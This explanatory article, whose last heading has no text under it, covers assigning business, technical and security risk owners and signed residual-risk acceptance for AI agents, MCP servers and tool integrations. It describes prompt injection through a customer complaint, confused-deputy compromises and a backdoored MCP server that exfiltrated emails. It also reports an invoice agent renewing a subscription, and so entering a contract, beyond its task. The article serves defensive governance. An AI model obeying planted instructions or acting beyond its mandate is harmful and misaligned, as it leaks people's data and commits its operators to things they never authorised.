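# Named risk owners and signed residual-risk acceptance for AI agents and their tools

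## AI agents, their tools and the basics of managing risk

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans steps and takes actions through other software, with limited human intervention. Companies use agents to answer customers, process refunds, write code and run IT helpdesks. An error about the returns policy that would cause a chatbot to misinform a customer can cause an agent to pay a refund that isn't due. The people who deploy agents therefore need to know in advance who is responsible for what an agent does.

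One way for an organisation to manage the risks of AI agents is to name a risk owner for each agent and each tool it can use. A risk owner is a person who answers for a given risk and has the authority to manage it. Someone senior enough then signs to accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. The first step is already official advice. In the Australian Signals Directorate's May 2026 guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the cyber security agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (the "Five Eyes" countries) tell organisations to define risk ownership for agents in their policies.

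The practice raises the questions of why organisations split ownership among business, technical and security people when one name would be simpler, and what a signed acceptance should say. Another question is whether naming owners and signing acceptances changes outcomes or mostly produces a record to cite afterwards.

### What an agent consists of

There is no agreed definition of an agent. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges this and instead lists common features, which are that agents plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. In IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an agent is usually built around a language model, which processes information about the situation and produces the next step. The system also includes written instructions, a memory, tools, and usually some limits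 and a log of what happened.

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy, two properties that people often confuse. The action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and their permissions. Autonomy is the agent's freedom to choose how to pursue a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. A software agent that can search and read any file to diagnose a fault, but cannot change one, has a lot of autonomy and a small action-space. Another agent might be able to browse the web and rewrite files, but have little autonomy because a person must approve each step. Human involvement can range from approving every action, to approving only the critical ones, to auditing a sample afterwards.

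### Tools, MCP servers and integrations

A tool is software that an agent can call to read data or to act, such as a database query or a payment function. The agent's software gives the language model a list of available tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a specification of the inputs it needs. The model only produces text, so when a tool looks useful for the task, the model outputs a request with the tool's name and inputs. Conventional software passes the request to the tool and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next step.

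At first, developers had to build each of these connections separately. In November 2024 Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, released a common standard for them, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* says the reason was that every new data source needed its own custom implementation. On the Model Context Protocol website, the maintainers compare it to a USB-C port, which lets many devices use the same plug. Anthropic later gave the protocol to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, and products including ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot have adopted it, according to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*.

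An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through this protocol. It may run inside the company that uses the agent or belong to someone else, and one agent can connect to several servers at once. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and call them without a person picking one. It also recommends that the people who build applications always let a human refuse a call, but the protocol cannot enforce this. According to the US National Security Agency's paper *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), many implementations have no authentication.

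The useful unit for thinking about risk is the integration, which is one agent's connection to one tool or system, with its permissions. One integration with a system can be harmless while another with the same system is dangerous. For example, the NSA describes how users of the MCP server for GitHub, where programmers store code, gave its tools blanket permission to read and write across their public and private repositories. A malicious tool could then copy private material into a public place, which a narrower permission would have prevented.

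### An invented example: the refund agent

In this invented example, a retailer runs an agent that handles 20,000 refund requests a month. When a customer writes in, the agent looks up the order, compares it with the returns policy, pays or refuses the refund, and emails the customer. It has three tools: one reads the order database, one issues refunds of up to £200, and one sends email through an MCP server that another company runs.

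The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) mentions refunds among the jobs that firms may already be giving to agents. Under the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for its agent as it would be for an employee, even if another firm designed or supplied the agent. Breaches of consumer law can cost a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. A refund agent can lose the retailer money by being too generous, or deprive customers of money they are legally owed by being too strict. The CMA gives the example of an agent that overlooks an extended returns policy when deciding who can claim.

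### Why permissions matter as much as the model

The Five Eyes agencies emphasise an agent's privileges, rather than the quality of its model, as the source of its risk. They write that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk they can introduce", and they illustrate this with a hypothetical case.

An organisation sets up an agent to manage procurement approvals and correspondence with vendors. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract files, and it reviews those permissions only once, at launch. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and inherits all the agent's permissions. The attacker can now alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The audit logs look legitimate because every action carries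 the identity of a trusted agent, which delays detection.

Security specialists call this pattern a "confused deputy", in which someone with little authority gets a trusted party with more authority to act for them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also describe a smaller case, in which an insider outside the IT group asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because it has the necessary permissions.

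These are illustrations by the agencies, so they don't show how often such things happen. The mechanism is still sound, and it doesn't require a bad model. A better model might refuse some of the attacker's requests, but its permissions would be just as broad. The label "low-risk" wasn't necessarily a mistake either, since the compromised tool may well have been harmless on its own, but nobody had assessed the risk of attaching it to that agent.

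Combinations of tools have a similar effect even when none of the tools is compromised. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers (2026) point out that the risk of an email search tool depends on what else the agent can reach. They use a test from the software developer Simon Willison, who calls the combination of three capabilities the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Language models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from those an attacker has planted in a web page or a message, so a planted instruction can make an agent with all three capabilities fetch private data and send it out.

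The refund agent has all three: its order database holds customers' details, anyone can send it a request, and its email tool can send messages to outside addresses. A complaint about a broken kettle could contain a line telling the agent to email other people's orders to a stranger. Some models might follow that instruction, but whether doing so causes any damage depends on the tools. An email tool that could write only to the address on the order in question would block that route.

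Tool descriptions are a weak basis for judging a tool's risk. A server's developer can mark a tool as read-only, but the Model Context Protocol maintainers treat such marks as hints and note that a tool marked read-only may still delete files. The NSA also warns that a server can gain new capabilities or data access after users have approved it, often without triggering a new review.

An integration much like the retailer's third one has already gone wrong in practice. In September 2025 an attacker published an MCP server that impersonated the email company Postmark. By Postmark's account, the attacker built up trust over 15 versions and then, in version 1.0.16, added a backdoor that secretly copied users' emails to an external server. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious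 version to 17 September, so if both accounts are right, the attacker built that trust in two days. The package was getting about 1,500 downloads a week, according to The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party*, though the number of organisations that lost data could be much smaller. Anyone who had checked and approved the tool on 16 September would not have checked the version with the backdoor, which was released the next day.

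### Risk, controls and the four responses

US federal guidance defines risk as "the effect of uncertainty on objectives", which is correct but doesn't help much when assessing a refund agent. A more practical definition combines how likely an event is with how bad its consequences would be. Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025) call this combination "exposure" in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

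IMDA lists factors that raise each part of an agent's risk. Consequences grow with access to sensitive data, permission to change things as well as read them, and actions that are hard to undo. Likelihood grows with autonomy, task complexity and exposure to outside systems. Several of these factors apply to the refund agent. For example, nobody can unsend its emails, and money is hard to recover once a customer has it.

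Both parts matter because one agent can carry very different risks. If the refund agent wrongly approves one request in a hundred, it makes 200 bad payments a month, costing at most £40,000, and the retailer would probably notice and adjust. A leak of the order database might happen once in many years or never, but the retailer could not undo it.

A control is a measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. For agents, IMDA describes access controls, which restrict what the agent can see or change; guardrails, which monitor and constrain its behaviour; and human approvals. It prefers limits built into the system's design to limits that depend on the model following instructions. For example, if the payment function rejects refunds above £200, the cap holds whatever the model outputs, whereas a cleverly worded complaint might get round a cap written only in the agent's instructions.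 Enforcing the cap in the payment function still doesn't limit how many refunds go out.

The four usual responses to a risk are to avoid it, reduce it through controls, transfer it or accept it. Some lists, such as the one in NIST's *Prioritizing Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management*, add sharing it. The retailer could avoid the risk of bad payments by removing the payment tool and having the agent draft decisions for staff. It could reduce that risk with the cap, or by sending odd-looking requests to a person. It could transfer some of the cost of a leak through insurance or its contract with the email company. A contract can shift the cost, but the CMA would still hold the retailer responsible for how its agent treated customers.

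In practice, organisations combine these responses within a single agent. Dayos, an automation company whose case IMDA includes in its framework, replaced its internal IT ticketing system with an agent. It first scored each type of ticket on how bad an error would be, whether it could be undone, and whether a human could realistically review each step. The agent does not handle production deployments or security changes, which make up about 10% of tickets, so Dayos avoids that risk. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve before it runs. The agent handles the remaining 60%, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Because Dayos can reverse errors on these tickets, it accepts that some will occur. The case study reports licence savings of $121,000 a year but no error rates, so it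 does not show how well Dayos sorted its risks.

Unlike the other three responses, acceptance can happen by default. IMDA notes that some risk always remains after the controls are in place, and that organisations should determine whether it is tolerable. An organisation that switches the agent on without doing this has accepted the remaining risk without assessing it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The refund agent reads customers' orders and pays out money, so its work is hard to describe that way. The retailer may still have good reasons to go ahead, but someone there has to weigh them against the risk.

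## What it means to own a risk

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a risk owner as a "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage a risk". The wording dates from ISO's 2009 risk management vocabulary, and industries far from software use it too, including drilling, where it appears in the IADC lexicon entry *Risk Owner*. An owner needs both accountability and authority. Without the authority to change the refund agent, they would be blamed for other people's decisions, and without having to explain its results, they would have less reason to be careful.

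### Roles that look like risk ownership

Several people at the retailer could plausibly claim to own the refund agent. A system owner runs one system, such as the order database, but may have no say over what agents do with its data. A control owner, such as the engineer who maintains the £200 refund cap, keeps one control working. That cap could work perfectly while the agent paid out thousands of undeserved £150 refunds. An executive sponsor backs the project and secures its funding, but usually doesn't follow what the agent does from week to week.

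The risk owner has to decide what to do about the risk as a whole. Packt's *Risk owners and control owners* advises giving each risk a single owner, a manager or executive who can provide the budget and order a response. That usually rules out the engineer in charge of the cap.

Owning a risk is also different from approving single actions. Suppose a clerk has to approve any refund above £100. The clerk decides whether each customer gets the money, but not whether an agent should handle refunds at all or whether £100 is the right threshold. The clerk could approve hundreds of refunds a day without anyone noticing that many go to the same few addresses. IMDA recommends that organisations audit whether such approvals still work, for instance by monitoring how often people override the agent and how long they take to respond. The risk owner has to arrange this audit because the clerk can't audit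 their own attention.

PwC Singapore separates these roles for three agents that draft sections of internal reports, according to a case study in IMDA's framework. A "use case owner" confirms that the business needs the system and remains accountable for its responsible use and for adequate human oversight. A technology risk team advises on controls. The team that built the application maintains it and watches for changes in the underlying models.

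Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, propose a narrower term, the "responsibility anchor". An anchor is a person, or an established role in an organisation, with formal authority to accept or reject the residual risk of a piece of software or a key part of it. In their model, an agent can do the work but can never be an anchor. They also separate this authority from technical permission. An administrator who can merge new code into a product may have no right to accept the business risk of doing so, while a compliance officer who cannot release software may have that right.

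To find out who the anchor really is, Wang and Liu compare the written rules, what the software lets people do, and who approves or overrides changes in practice. They hold that if these disagree, nobody can validly accept the change until someone resolves the conflict. This demanding rule would probably hold up a lot of work in companies with outdated organisation charts. Their proposal is theoretical and they have not tested it. Still, a company could run the same comparison on anyone it lists as a risk owner, and it would quickly find the owners who hold the role only on paper.

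### Four conditions for real ownership

The ISO definition leaves open what a person needs in order to have "authority to manage" a risk. When an agent goes wrong, managing the risk means noticing the problem, limiting the damage and then correcting the cause. Accountability adds that the person will have to explain how they handled it. Ownership is therefore real only if four things are true:

- The owner knows what the agent does, including which tools it can use and what it has been doing lately.
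- The owner can restrict or stop it.
- The owner has the means to fix it, such as a budget, engineers or a contract with the supplier.
- The owner will have to answer for it to someone who can reward or punish them.

Stopping an agent and fixing it are separate conditions because they take different amounts of time and often involve different people. An owner who can only stop the agent has to choose between a faulty agent and no agent. Without the agent, the retailer's staff would have to handle nearly 700 refunds a day by hand, so the owner will be tempted to leave a slightly faulty agent running.

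An owner can rely on other people to meet the four conditions, provided those people act when the owner needs them to. Almost every owner will have to, because the executive with the budget usually leaves the agent's logs to engineers who have no budget. A company can test whether the arrangement works by having the head of customer service phone at nine on a Saturday evening and checking whether the refunds stop by ten.

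The Australian government similarly expects the owner of an AI use case to have the relevant skills or be able to call on people who do. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability*, each government agency appoints "accountable officials", who answer for its AI policy as a whole, and an "accountable use case owner" for each use of AI that the policy covers. The use case owner must register the use, assess its impact, monitor it and repeat the assessment when necessary, but can delegate these tasks.

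The Australian standard covers knowledge and accountability well, but is weaker on authority. The Digital Transformation Agency advises agencies to choose accountable officials with the "authority and influence" to carry out the policy. It mostly asks for skills in use case owners, although owners of high-risk uses must also be able to manage the risks. So an agency could apparently complete the register for an ordinary use of AI by naming someone who cannot switch it off.

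### Hard cases

Some risk owners cannot revoke their agent's credentials, the keys and passwords that let it into other systems. This is the normal arrangement in Microsoft Entra Agent ID, a product that gives each agent its own account in a company's user directory. In this product, a "sponsor" is a business person who answers for the agent's purpose and decides whether the company still needs it. An "owner", in Microsoft's narrower sense, is a technical administrator who manages the agent's settings and credentials. Whoever creates an agent identity must give it a sponsor, but a technical owner is optional.

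The sponsor can't manage the agent's credentials but can disable the agent. Disabling it blocks users from reaching it and prevents it from getting new tokens, the temporary passes it needs to enter other systems. According to Entra Diff's *Manage Agent Identities End User* (2026), part of a website that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, the sponsor must then ask a technical owner or an administrator to turn the agent back on. This seems sensible, because stopping a healthy agent by mistake usually does less harm than restarting a compromised one.

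The sponsor's off switch stops the whole agent, though. The head of customer service could halt all refunds, but would need a technical colleague to remove the email tool and leave the rest running. If nobody has filled the optional role, that colleague may be a central administrator who has never heard of the refund agent. The switch also cuts only the access that runs through Microsoft's directory. If the agent uses a separate key from the email company, someone has to cancel it with that company.

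A committee can own a risk under the ISO definition, which allows the owner to be an "entity". It can know a lot about an agent and may well have a budget. But a committee that meets monthly can't stop an agent on a Saturday night, and when a decision goes wrong, each member can blame the others. The Digital Transformation Agency partly avoids this problem by letting an agency name either an individual or "the chair of a body" as an accountable official, so that one person is still answerable.

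Microsoft lets companies name a group as an agent's sponsor, and every member can then disable the agent. This means somebody is usually available to stop it, but it helps much less with deciding who answers for it. Microsoft's *Sponsor group type requirements for agent identities* (2026) explains that when an administrator looks up "who is responsible for this agent?", the answer must come back quickly and reliably. Yet an agent identity can have up to 100 sponsors, including five groups, and a list that long hardly answers the question. A company could instead let a group disable the agent while making one person accountable for it.

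When many teams share an MCP server, the person who runs it knows what its tools do, but not what each agent combines them with. Describing how it governs these servers internally, Microsoft writes that every server has an owner, an approval record and a "contract" describing what the server is supposed to do. Before a server goes live, its owner declares its tools, the data it touches, how callers prove their identity and who is on call. When an agent connects, its software compares the tool descriptions with the approved contract and blocks the call if they differ. This check catches changes to the descriptions, but would miss a malicious update that left them alone, as the Postmark impostor's backdoor could have done.

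The server's owner can meet all four conditions for the server, but not for every agent that uses it, so each integration also needs an owner on the agent's side. That person should have a separate kill switch, because the server's owner may hesitate to cut off twenty teams over a problem with one. Microsoft has kill switches in the agent's software and at the gateway that handles calls to remote servers. It can also block destructive actions while letting agents read data, which makes the decision to stop an agent less drastic.

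It is harder for the owner to know what is going on when an agent creates other agents, as when the refund agent starts a helper for each disputed order. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, warn that accountability can get lost and access can grow each time one agent delegates to another. IMDA adds that current authentication systems, which typically assume a single, unique individual, have difficulty when agents start sub-agents.

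The head of customer service can't follow every helper, but may not need to. Wang and Liu point out that the chain of delegation differs from the structure of responsibility for risks. In their example, a founder who goes from one coding agent to twenty is still the person who accepts or rejects the risk. The founder does need to know the rules that the extra agents run under. For the refund agent, these would cover which tools a helper can use, how many helpers can run at once, and whether stopping the main agent stops them too. IMDA also advises that an agent's permissions should generally be non-transferable, which would prevent the refund agent from passing its payment tool to a helper.

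Customers can't see much of how an agent built into a supplier's software works, and they can't repair it. IMDA suggests settling security, performance and data protection in the contract, and reconsidering the deployment if gaps remain. Contracts work slowly, so the risk owner's main power is to restrict what the agent can reach. The pharmaceutical company MSD, another of IMDA's case studies, confines such agents to their supplier's own products by default, so they can't act freely across MSD's other data and systems.

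Sometimes the customer can't restrict an agent very precisely. Microsoft tells administrators who want to manage access to the Researcher and Analyst agents in Microsoft 365 to block them for the whole organisation, because the panel for choosing individual users is disabled. A customer's risk owner can't really own the design of an agent like that. They can own the decisions to use it and to connect it to the company's data, and the company should name them as the owner of those decisions.

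An owner who has left the company fails all four conditions, but the agent keeps running with the same permissions, and their name may stay in the records for months.

### Keeping a name attached to a running agent

The first step is to give each agent its own identity. If five agents share one account, nobody can tell from the logs which of them paid a refund, and disabling the account to shut out one agent shuts out the other four as well. IMDA recommends a unique identity that the agent can prove cryptographically, with a record of whether it is acting independently or for a particular user. A central system should issue and track all these identities, so that the organisation can spot anomalies and remove identities it no longer needs.

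IMDA also recommends tying each agent's identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. This is looser than naming a risk owner. A department, like a committee, leaves no single person accountable, and a supervising agent can't be held accountable at all, so the organisation has to follow the chain of responsibility up to a person.

Agents don't always start out with separate identities. In Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building agents, the agents in a project share one identity until someone publishes them and each gets its own, according to Microsoft's overview of agent governance. In September 2026, Microsoft began automatically moving agents made with Copilot Studio, another of its products, to a new kind of identity, according to Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*. Those agents had been running without this kind of identity.

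The next step is a register that connects each identity to a person. In Australia, each entry in an agency's register must include the use case owner's name and email address, a description of what the AI does and why, and its lifecycle stage ("discover", "operate" or "retire"). It must also include ratings for inherent risk (before new controls) and residual risk, and the date of the latest impact assessment. Entries for high-risk uses also need the dates of the last and next reviews. Agencies share their registers with the Digital Transformation Agency every six months, which gives someone outside the agency a chance to notice a missing or outdated name.

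These minimum fields cover AI in general and don't include an agent's tools or permissions. The refund agent's entry should list its three integrations, each with its permissions and the company that runs the tool. It should also name whoever can switch the agent off while the owner is away.

An organisation also has to look for agents and tools that nobody has registered. Microsoft wants to find unregistered MCP servers by collecting signals from laptops, code repositories, programming tools and its gateway. When it detects one, it plans to create a draft entry, notify the likely owner and block direct calls until someone has vetted the server. Microsoft describes much of this as a "goal state" that it has yet to reach. It also reports that reviews have become faster and unregistered servers rarer, but gives no figures.

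Making the name a compulsory field doesn't guarantee a real owner either. In Entra Agent ID, if an application creates an agent on a user's behalf and nobody specifies a sponsor, that user automatically becomes the sponsor. A developer who was only trying something out could end up accountable for an agent they have forgotten. The number of identities makes this worse. Kurtz and Krawiecka cite a ratio of more than 80 machine identities to every human one in businesses, counting service accounts and automated workflows as well as AI agents. If a company demands a named owner for every identity without deciding which ones matter, many of those owners will probably give theirs little attention.

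Ownership has to pass to someone else when the owner changes roles or leaves. In its governance overview, Microsoft writes that when an agent's sponsor leaves, sponsorship passes automatically to their manager, so that "there's always a human user accountable". But Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that unless administrators have set up notifications, the transfer happens silently, and the agent keeps its permissions while "no human actively knows they are now responsible".

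It isn't clear how automatic the transfer to the manager is. Microsoft's setup instructions for these workflows list it as an optional task for administrators to include. A company that depends on the transfer should test it with a dummy account.

A manager who inherits an agent this way has the power to disable it but doesn't know it exists. A better transfer would require the new owner to check what the agent does and whether it still needs each of its permissions, then confirm that they accept the role. Until they confirm, the company should treat the agent as having no owner.

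The last step is to suspend an agent when nobody can find an owner for it. This works best as the default, so the agent loses access unless a person acts to keep it. Microsoft does this for some permissions bundled into "access packages", which can have an end date. It notifies the sponsor as the date approaches, and if the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses that access.

In Microsoft 365 Copilot, an agent whose creator has left the organisation apparently keeps running by default until an administrator acts. Microsoft's *Admins can manage ownerless Copilot agents with new lifecycle controls* introduced a list of these agents, which administrators can block or delete. A later feature, described in Microsoft's *Admins can manage agents at scale with bulk lifecycle actions*, lets administrators reassign ownerless agents to managers in bulk.

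Entra Diff also describes a policy for inactive agents that Microsoft is previewing. The policy notifies owners after 60 days without activity, disables the agent's identity after 90 days and deletes it after 455. This would remove forgotten experiments, but it would not apply to a refund agent that handles hundreds of requests a day. A second set of policies in preview looks more useful for busy agents. They let a company require periodic reconfirmation and a minimum number of sponsors, and set a grace period before enforcement begins.

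The grace period matters because suspending an agent can also do harm. If the refund agent stopped without warning, hundreds of customers a day would wait for refunds, many of which the retailer legally owes. The retailer could give the former owner's manager a week to accept the role or find someone else, and have staff ready to process refunds by hand if the week ends without a new owner. During that week, a deputy would need to be able to switch the agent off. For the procurement agent in the Five Eyes agencies' example, which could alter contracts and approve payments, even a day without an owner may be too long.

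## Why business, technical and security owners are separate

Each risk needs a single owner, but an agent carries several risks at once. The refund agent could misapply the returns policy or start misbehaving after an update, and a stranger could trick it into leaking orders. One way to assign these risks is to divide them among three people. The business owner answers for why the company uses the agent, what it may do and what harm its errors cause. The technical owner answers for how engineers build, configure, monitor and switch off the agent. The security owner answers for how someone could attack or misuse the agent and its tools, and for the protections both need. At the retailer, these owners might be the head of customer service, an engineering manager and the head of security.

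The argument for having separate business, technical and security owners is that the risks take different knowledge to understand and different people have the power to limit them. Anyone who benefits from the agent also has a motive to understate its dangers, so they shouldn't be the one to assess it. Each claim faces a serious objection, and they don't all support the same arrangement.

### Different knowledge

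Some risks are visible only to people who know the business. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that discovers a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep processing invoices. The company's rules may permit both the vendor and the amount, so an engineer who checked each permission would find nothing wrong. But renewing the subscription means entering into a contract, which was not part of the job the agent was given.

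Technical changes can be just as hard for a business owner to spot. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) describes an agent that helps handle security incidents at Anthropic, where Clinton is deputy head of information security. In November 2025 the company moved the agent to a newer Claude model without changing its tools, permissions or prompts. During an incident soon afterwards, the agent found the cause of the fault before any human had arrived, then asked a second agent, which had access to the code, to write a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live, so little could have gone wrong. But a business owner who had approved the agent in October would have had no reason to think the approval was out of date.

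One objection to separate owners is that a single person could know everything the three roles require, or could ask. In *The Integrator Advantage*, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) argue that small and medium-sized companies need an "integrator" who understands the business process, the software, the access rights and the governance. Their position paper is not based on a field study, and they describe such people as scarce. But a company that has an integrator could reasonably give that person all three roles, and a company of twelve people may have no alternative.

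Two good advisers could give a single owner the necessary knowledge, but only if the owner knew when to consult them. Clinton's colleagues learned what their agent had done by reading its logs afterwards. A technical owner is responsible for reading such logs whether or not anyone asks.

### Different powers

It makes sense to give each risk to whoever can limit it, because someone who cannot act on a risk is its owner in name only. The head of customer service can change the returns policy, narrow the agent's task or bring back staff to process refunds by hand. The engineers can reverse an update, and the security team can cancel credentials or block an MCP server across the whole company.

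The company chose who holds these powers and could change that. But if the retailer gave its head of customer service administrator rights, it would create another powerful account for an attacker to steal, for someone who might use it twice a year. Microsoft separates sponsors from technical owners in Entra Agent ID partly to avoid such excessive permissions. During a security incident, the sponsor may still judge whether the agent's behaviour is expected.

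Some powers also can't move to one agent's owner because other agents depend on the same system, such as a shared MCP server. The objection is right for a small agent whose tools nobody else uses, where one person could hold all the powers.

### Different motives

If a refund takes five minutes by hand, the refund agent saves the head of customer service about 1,700 hours of work a month. If the order database leaks, customers and the legal department will deal with much of the damage. This can distort an assessment even if the head of customer service is honest, because they may settle every doubtful estimate in the agent's favour.

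The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) tells Australian officials to be "objective and honest" about risks, and warns that underestimating them could lead to inadequate risk management. The assessing officer can come from the business area that will use the AI, but an approving officer must also sign off the assessment.

The US state of Maryland relies less on honesty, because the staff who want an MCP server can never choose its security tier. Under the rules in *MCP Server Security* (Bhatt, 2026), the state's security office assigns every server to one of three tiers, which determine how callers must prove their identity. If the office can't confirm that a server only reads data, it applies the strictest tier, and the agency or the vendor has to prove otherwise.

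Security teams, however, have a reason to overstate dangers, because people blame them for a breach but rarely thank them for a refund that arrived on time. The business owner's bias also varies from risk to risk. If undeserved refunds come out of the customer service budget, as they might, the head of customer service has good reason to count them carefully. Motive is a stronger argument for separate owners when the gain and the loss fall on different people, as with a leak. Neither Maryland nor the Australian agency gives figures for how far requesters understate risks, so the size of the problem is a matter of judgement.

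### Separation of duties

The traditional remedy is separation of duties, which means no one person controls every step of a process that could do serious harm. For example, the clerk who adds a supplier to the payment system shouldn't also pay its invoices, so that fraud would require two people.

For US federal systems, NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) divides the work among several roles. The system owner buys or develops the system, runs it and makes sure it meets the security requirements. A system security officer looks after its security and serves as a principal adviser on its controls. A control assessor tests whether those controls work. The accepting official, whom NIST calls the "authorizing official", then decides whether the organisation should accept the remaining risk. One person may fill several roles if this creates no conflict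 of interest.

NIST nevertheless lets the business owner serve as the accepting official, so the person who gains from a system can also accept its risks. This is reasonable because accepting a risk means weighing it against a benefit, and someone with no stake in quick refunds would have little reason to accept the risk. The person who benefits may therefore make the decision, but should base it on somebody else's assessment.

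NIST's scheme leaves a gap even in this narrower principle, because the accepting official decides how independent the assessor must be, within the limits of law and policy. A business owner in that position could settle for a friendly assessor.

A more basic objection is that independent assessors know less than the people they assess. They depend on the system owner for access and documents, and their assessments take time. Clinton reports that people avoid official routes because they are slow, and that compliance staff at Anthropic have built agents for their own work on an internal platform. Those staff presumably understand their agents better than an outside assessor would. But an assessor can learn how an agent works, and its builder can't easily become indifferent to whether it launches. An independent assessment is probably worth the delay for an agent that pays out money, though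 the builder's knowledge may matter more for one that drafts answers to questionnaires.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners apply the same principle to the software, recommending that agents have separate roles, such as "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries between them. The retailer could have one agent read complaints and another issue payments, so that an instruction planted in a complaint wouldn't reach the payment tool directly. This limits what one compromised agent can do, but if the head of customer service owns and assesses both agents, it doesn't change that person's motives.

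Many large organisations use the "three lines" model to divide responsibility for risk among their staff. The first line is the people who run the business and own its risks. The second line is specialists, such as compliance and risk teams, who set standards and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which checks both and reports to the board.

The business and technical owners both belong to the first of the three lines because they run the agent together. The security owner acts as second line when challenging their plans, but as first line when the security team issues the agent's credentials or runs the gateway that filters its calls. Someone outside the security team should check those controls. Auditors don't own any of the agent's risks because they would then have to audit themselves.

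### What the frameworks prescribe

IMDA, NIST, the Digital Transformation Agency and the Five Eyes agencies have published advice on who should be accountable for what, but none tells organisations to name a business owner, a technical owner and a security owner for each agent.

IMDA comes closest. It assigns duties to four groups:

- Key decision makers, such as board members and department heads, set the goals, the permitted uses and the limits on data access.
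- Product teams design, test and monitor the agent, and teach people how to use it.
- Cybersecurity teams define baseline protections and regularly try to break in.
- Users follow the usage policies, attend training and report problems.

The first three groups roughly match the three owners, but IMDA presents the list as an illustration and assigns the duties to groups of people. Also, a board member who sets policy for all of a company's agents is too far removed from the refund agent to own its risks.

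PwC Singapore's report-drafting agents have a use case owner, a technology risk team and a team of builders. In a fourth role, subject specialists must check each draft for accuracy and completeness before anyone relies on it. The technology risk team covers both security and compliance but only advises, so there is no separate security owner. The case study describes the roles but not how well the arrangement works.

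NIST implies a similar division, but for information systems in general, and its system security officer gives advice, whereas a security owner would make decisions. The Digital Transformation Agency recommends that Australian agencies consider splitting accountability for a use of AI between business and technology areas. Its impact assessment guidance lists seven further kinds of responsibility, from deciding to use the AI to stopping it in an emergency, and suggests dividing them among several officers where feasible. Neither of the Digital Transformation Agency's documents mentions a security owner. The Five Eyes agencies advise organisations to define risk ownership in policy but don't specify who the owners should be.

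The explicit division into business, technical and security owners comes mostly from practitioners. NHI Management Group, which publishes guidance on the identities of machines and AI agents, recommends it for MCP servers in *Who should own the risk when an AI assistant connects*. Under this division, the platform team owns the running server, the security or identity team owns policy and credentials, and the business owner is responsible for acceptable use and the sensitivity of the data. The group acknowledges that there is no universal standard yet, and its own advice on who is ultimately accountable for a server varies. The same page assigns accountability to the team that deployed or approved the server, while the group's *Who should be accountable for MCP governance failures?* spreads it across all three owners.

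Other practitioners name only two owners. Koch and Wellbrock's minimum for governing an agent includes a business owner and a technical owner, but covers security through permissions, audit trails and a kill switch. Microsoft calls the same two roles sponsor and owner, and allows software to fill the technical one. A company that also wants a security owner has to justify that role itself, because it can't cite an official rule for it.

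### Whether several owners means none

The main argument against separate owners is that each can leave the agent's problems to the others. An article on the technology news site SiliconANGLE argues that if everyone owns the agent, "no one owns the outcome". IMDA also warns that involving many people over an agent's life diffuses accountability.

In a hypothetical case from the Five Eyes agencies, an organisation has an agent that sorts customer support tickets and adds a scheduling component from another company without properly reviewing the component's privileges. An attacker takes over the component, uses it to reach functions for managing customers' accounts, and then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

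The agencies don't describe who owned what, but three conscientious owners could easily have let this through. The business owner would have received the scheduling they asked for, the technical owner would have seen that the component worked, and the security owner might never have heard of it, because scheduling doesn't sound like a security matter.

The usual reply is to have several owners but only one person who accepts the risk. IF4IT's *AI Agents Inventory and Attributes*, a template for agent registers, lists a business owner, who can be a "function", and a technical owner, who can be a team. It also lists an "accountable individual", a single named person who ultimately answers for the agent. NHI Management Group splits ownership by area but has one accountable business owner coordinate it all. NIST likewise lets only the authorizing official accept security and privacy risks.

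This reply deals well with deadlock and blame, because the accepting official can decide when the owners disagree and has to explain any harm the agent causes. It helps less with risks that all the owners miss, because the official mostly knows what they report. NIST notes that these officials can have a narrow or localised view of risk, and adds a "risk executive" function to look across the whole organisation.

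The company can close some of the gaps with two rules. The business owner holds any unclaimed risk until someone else takes it, and no new tool goes live until all three owners have seen it. With either rule, the company might have caught the scheduling component. Both rules take time, and for an agent that books meeting rooms, it would be better to have one owner with a checklist.

### Whether security should own risk or only advise

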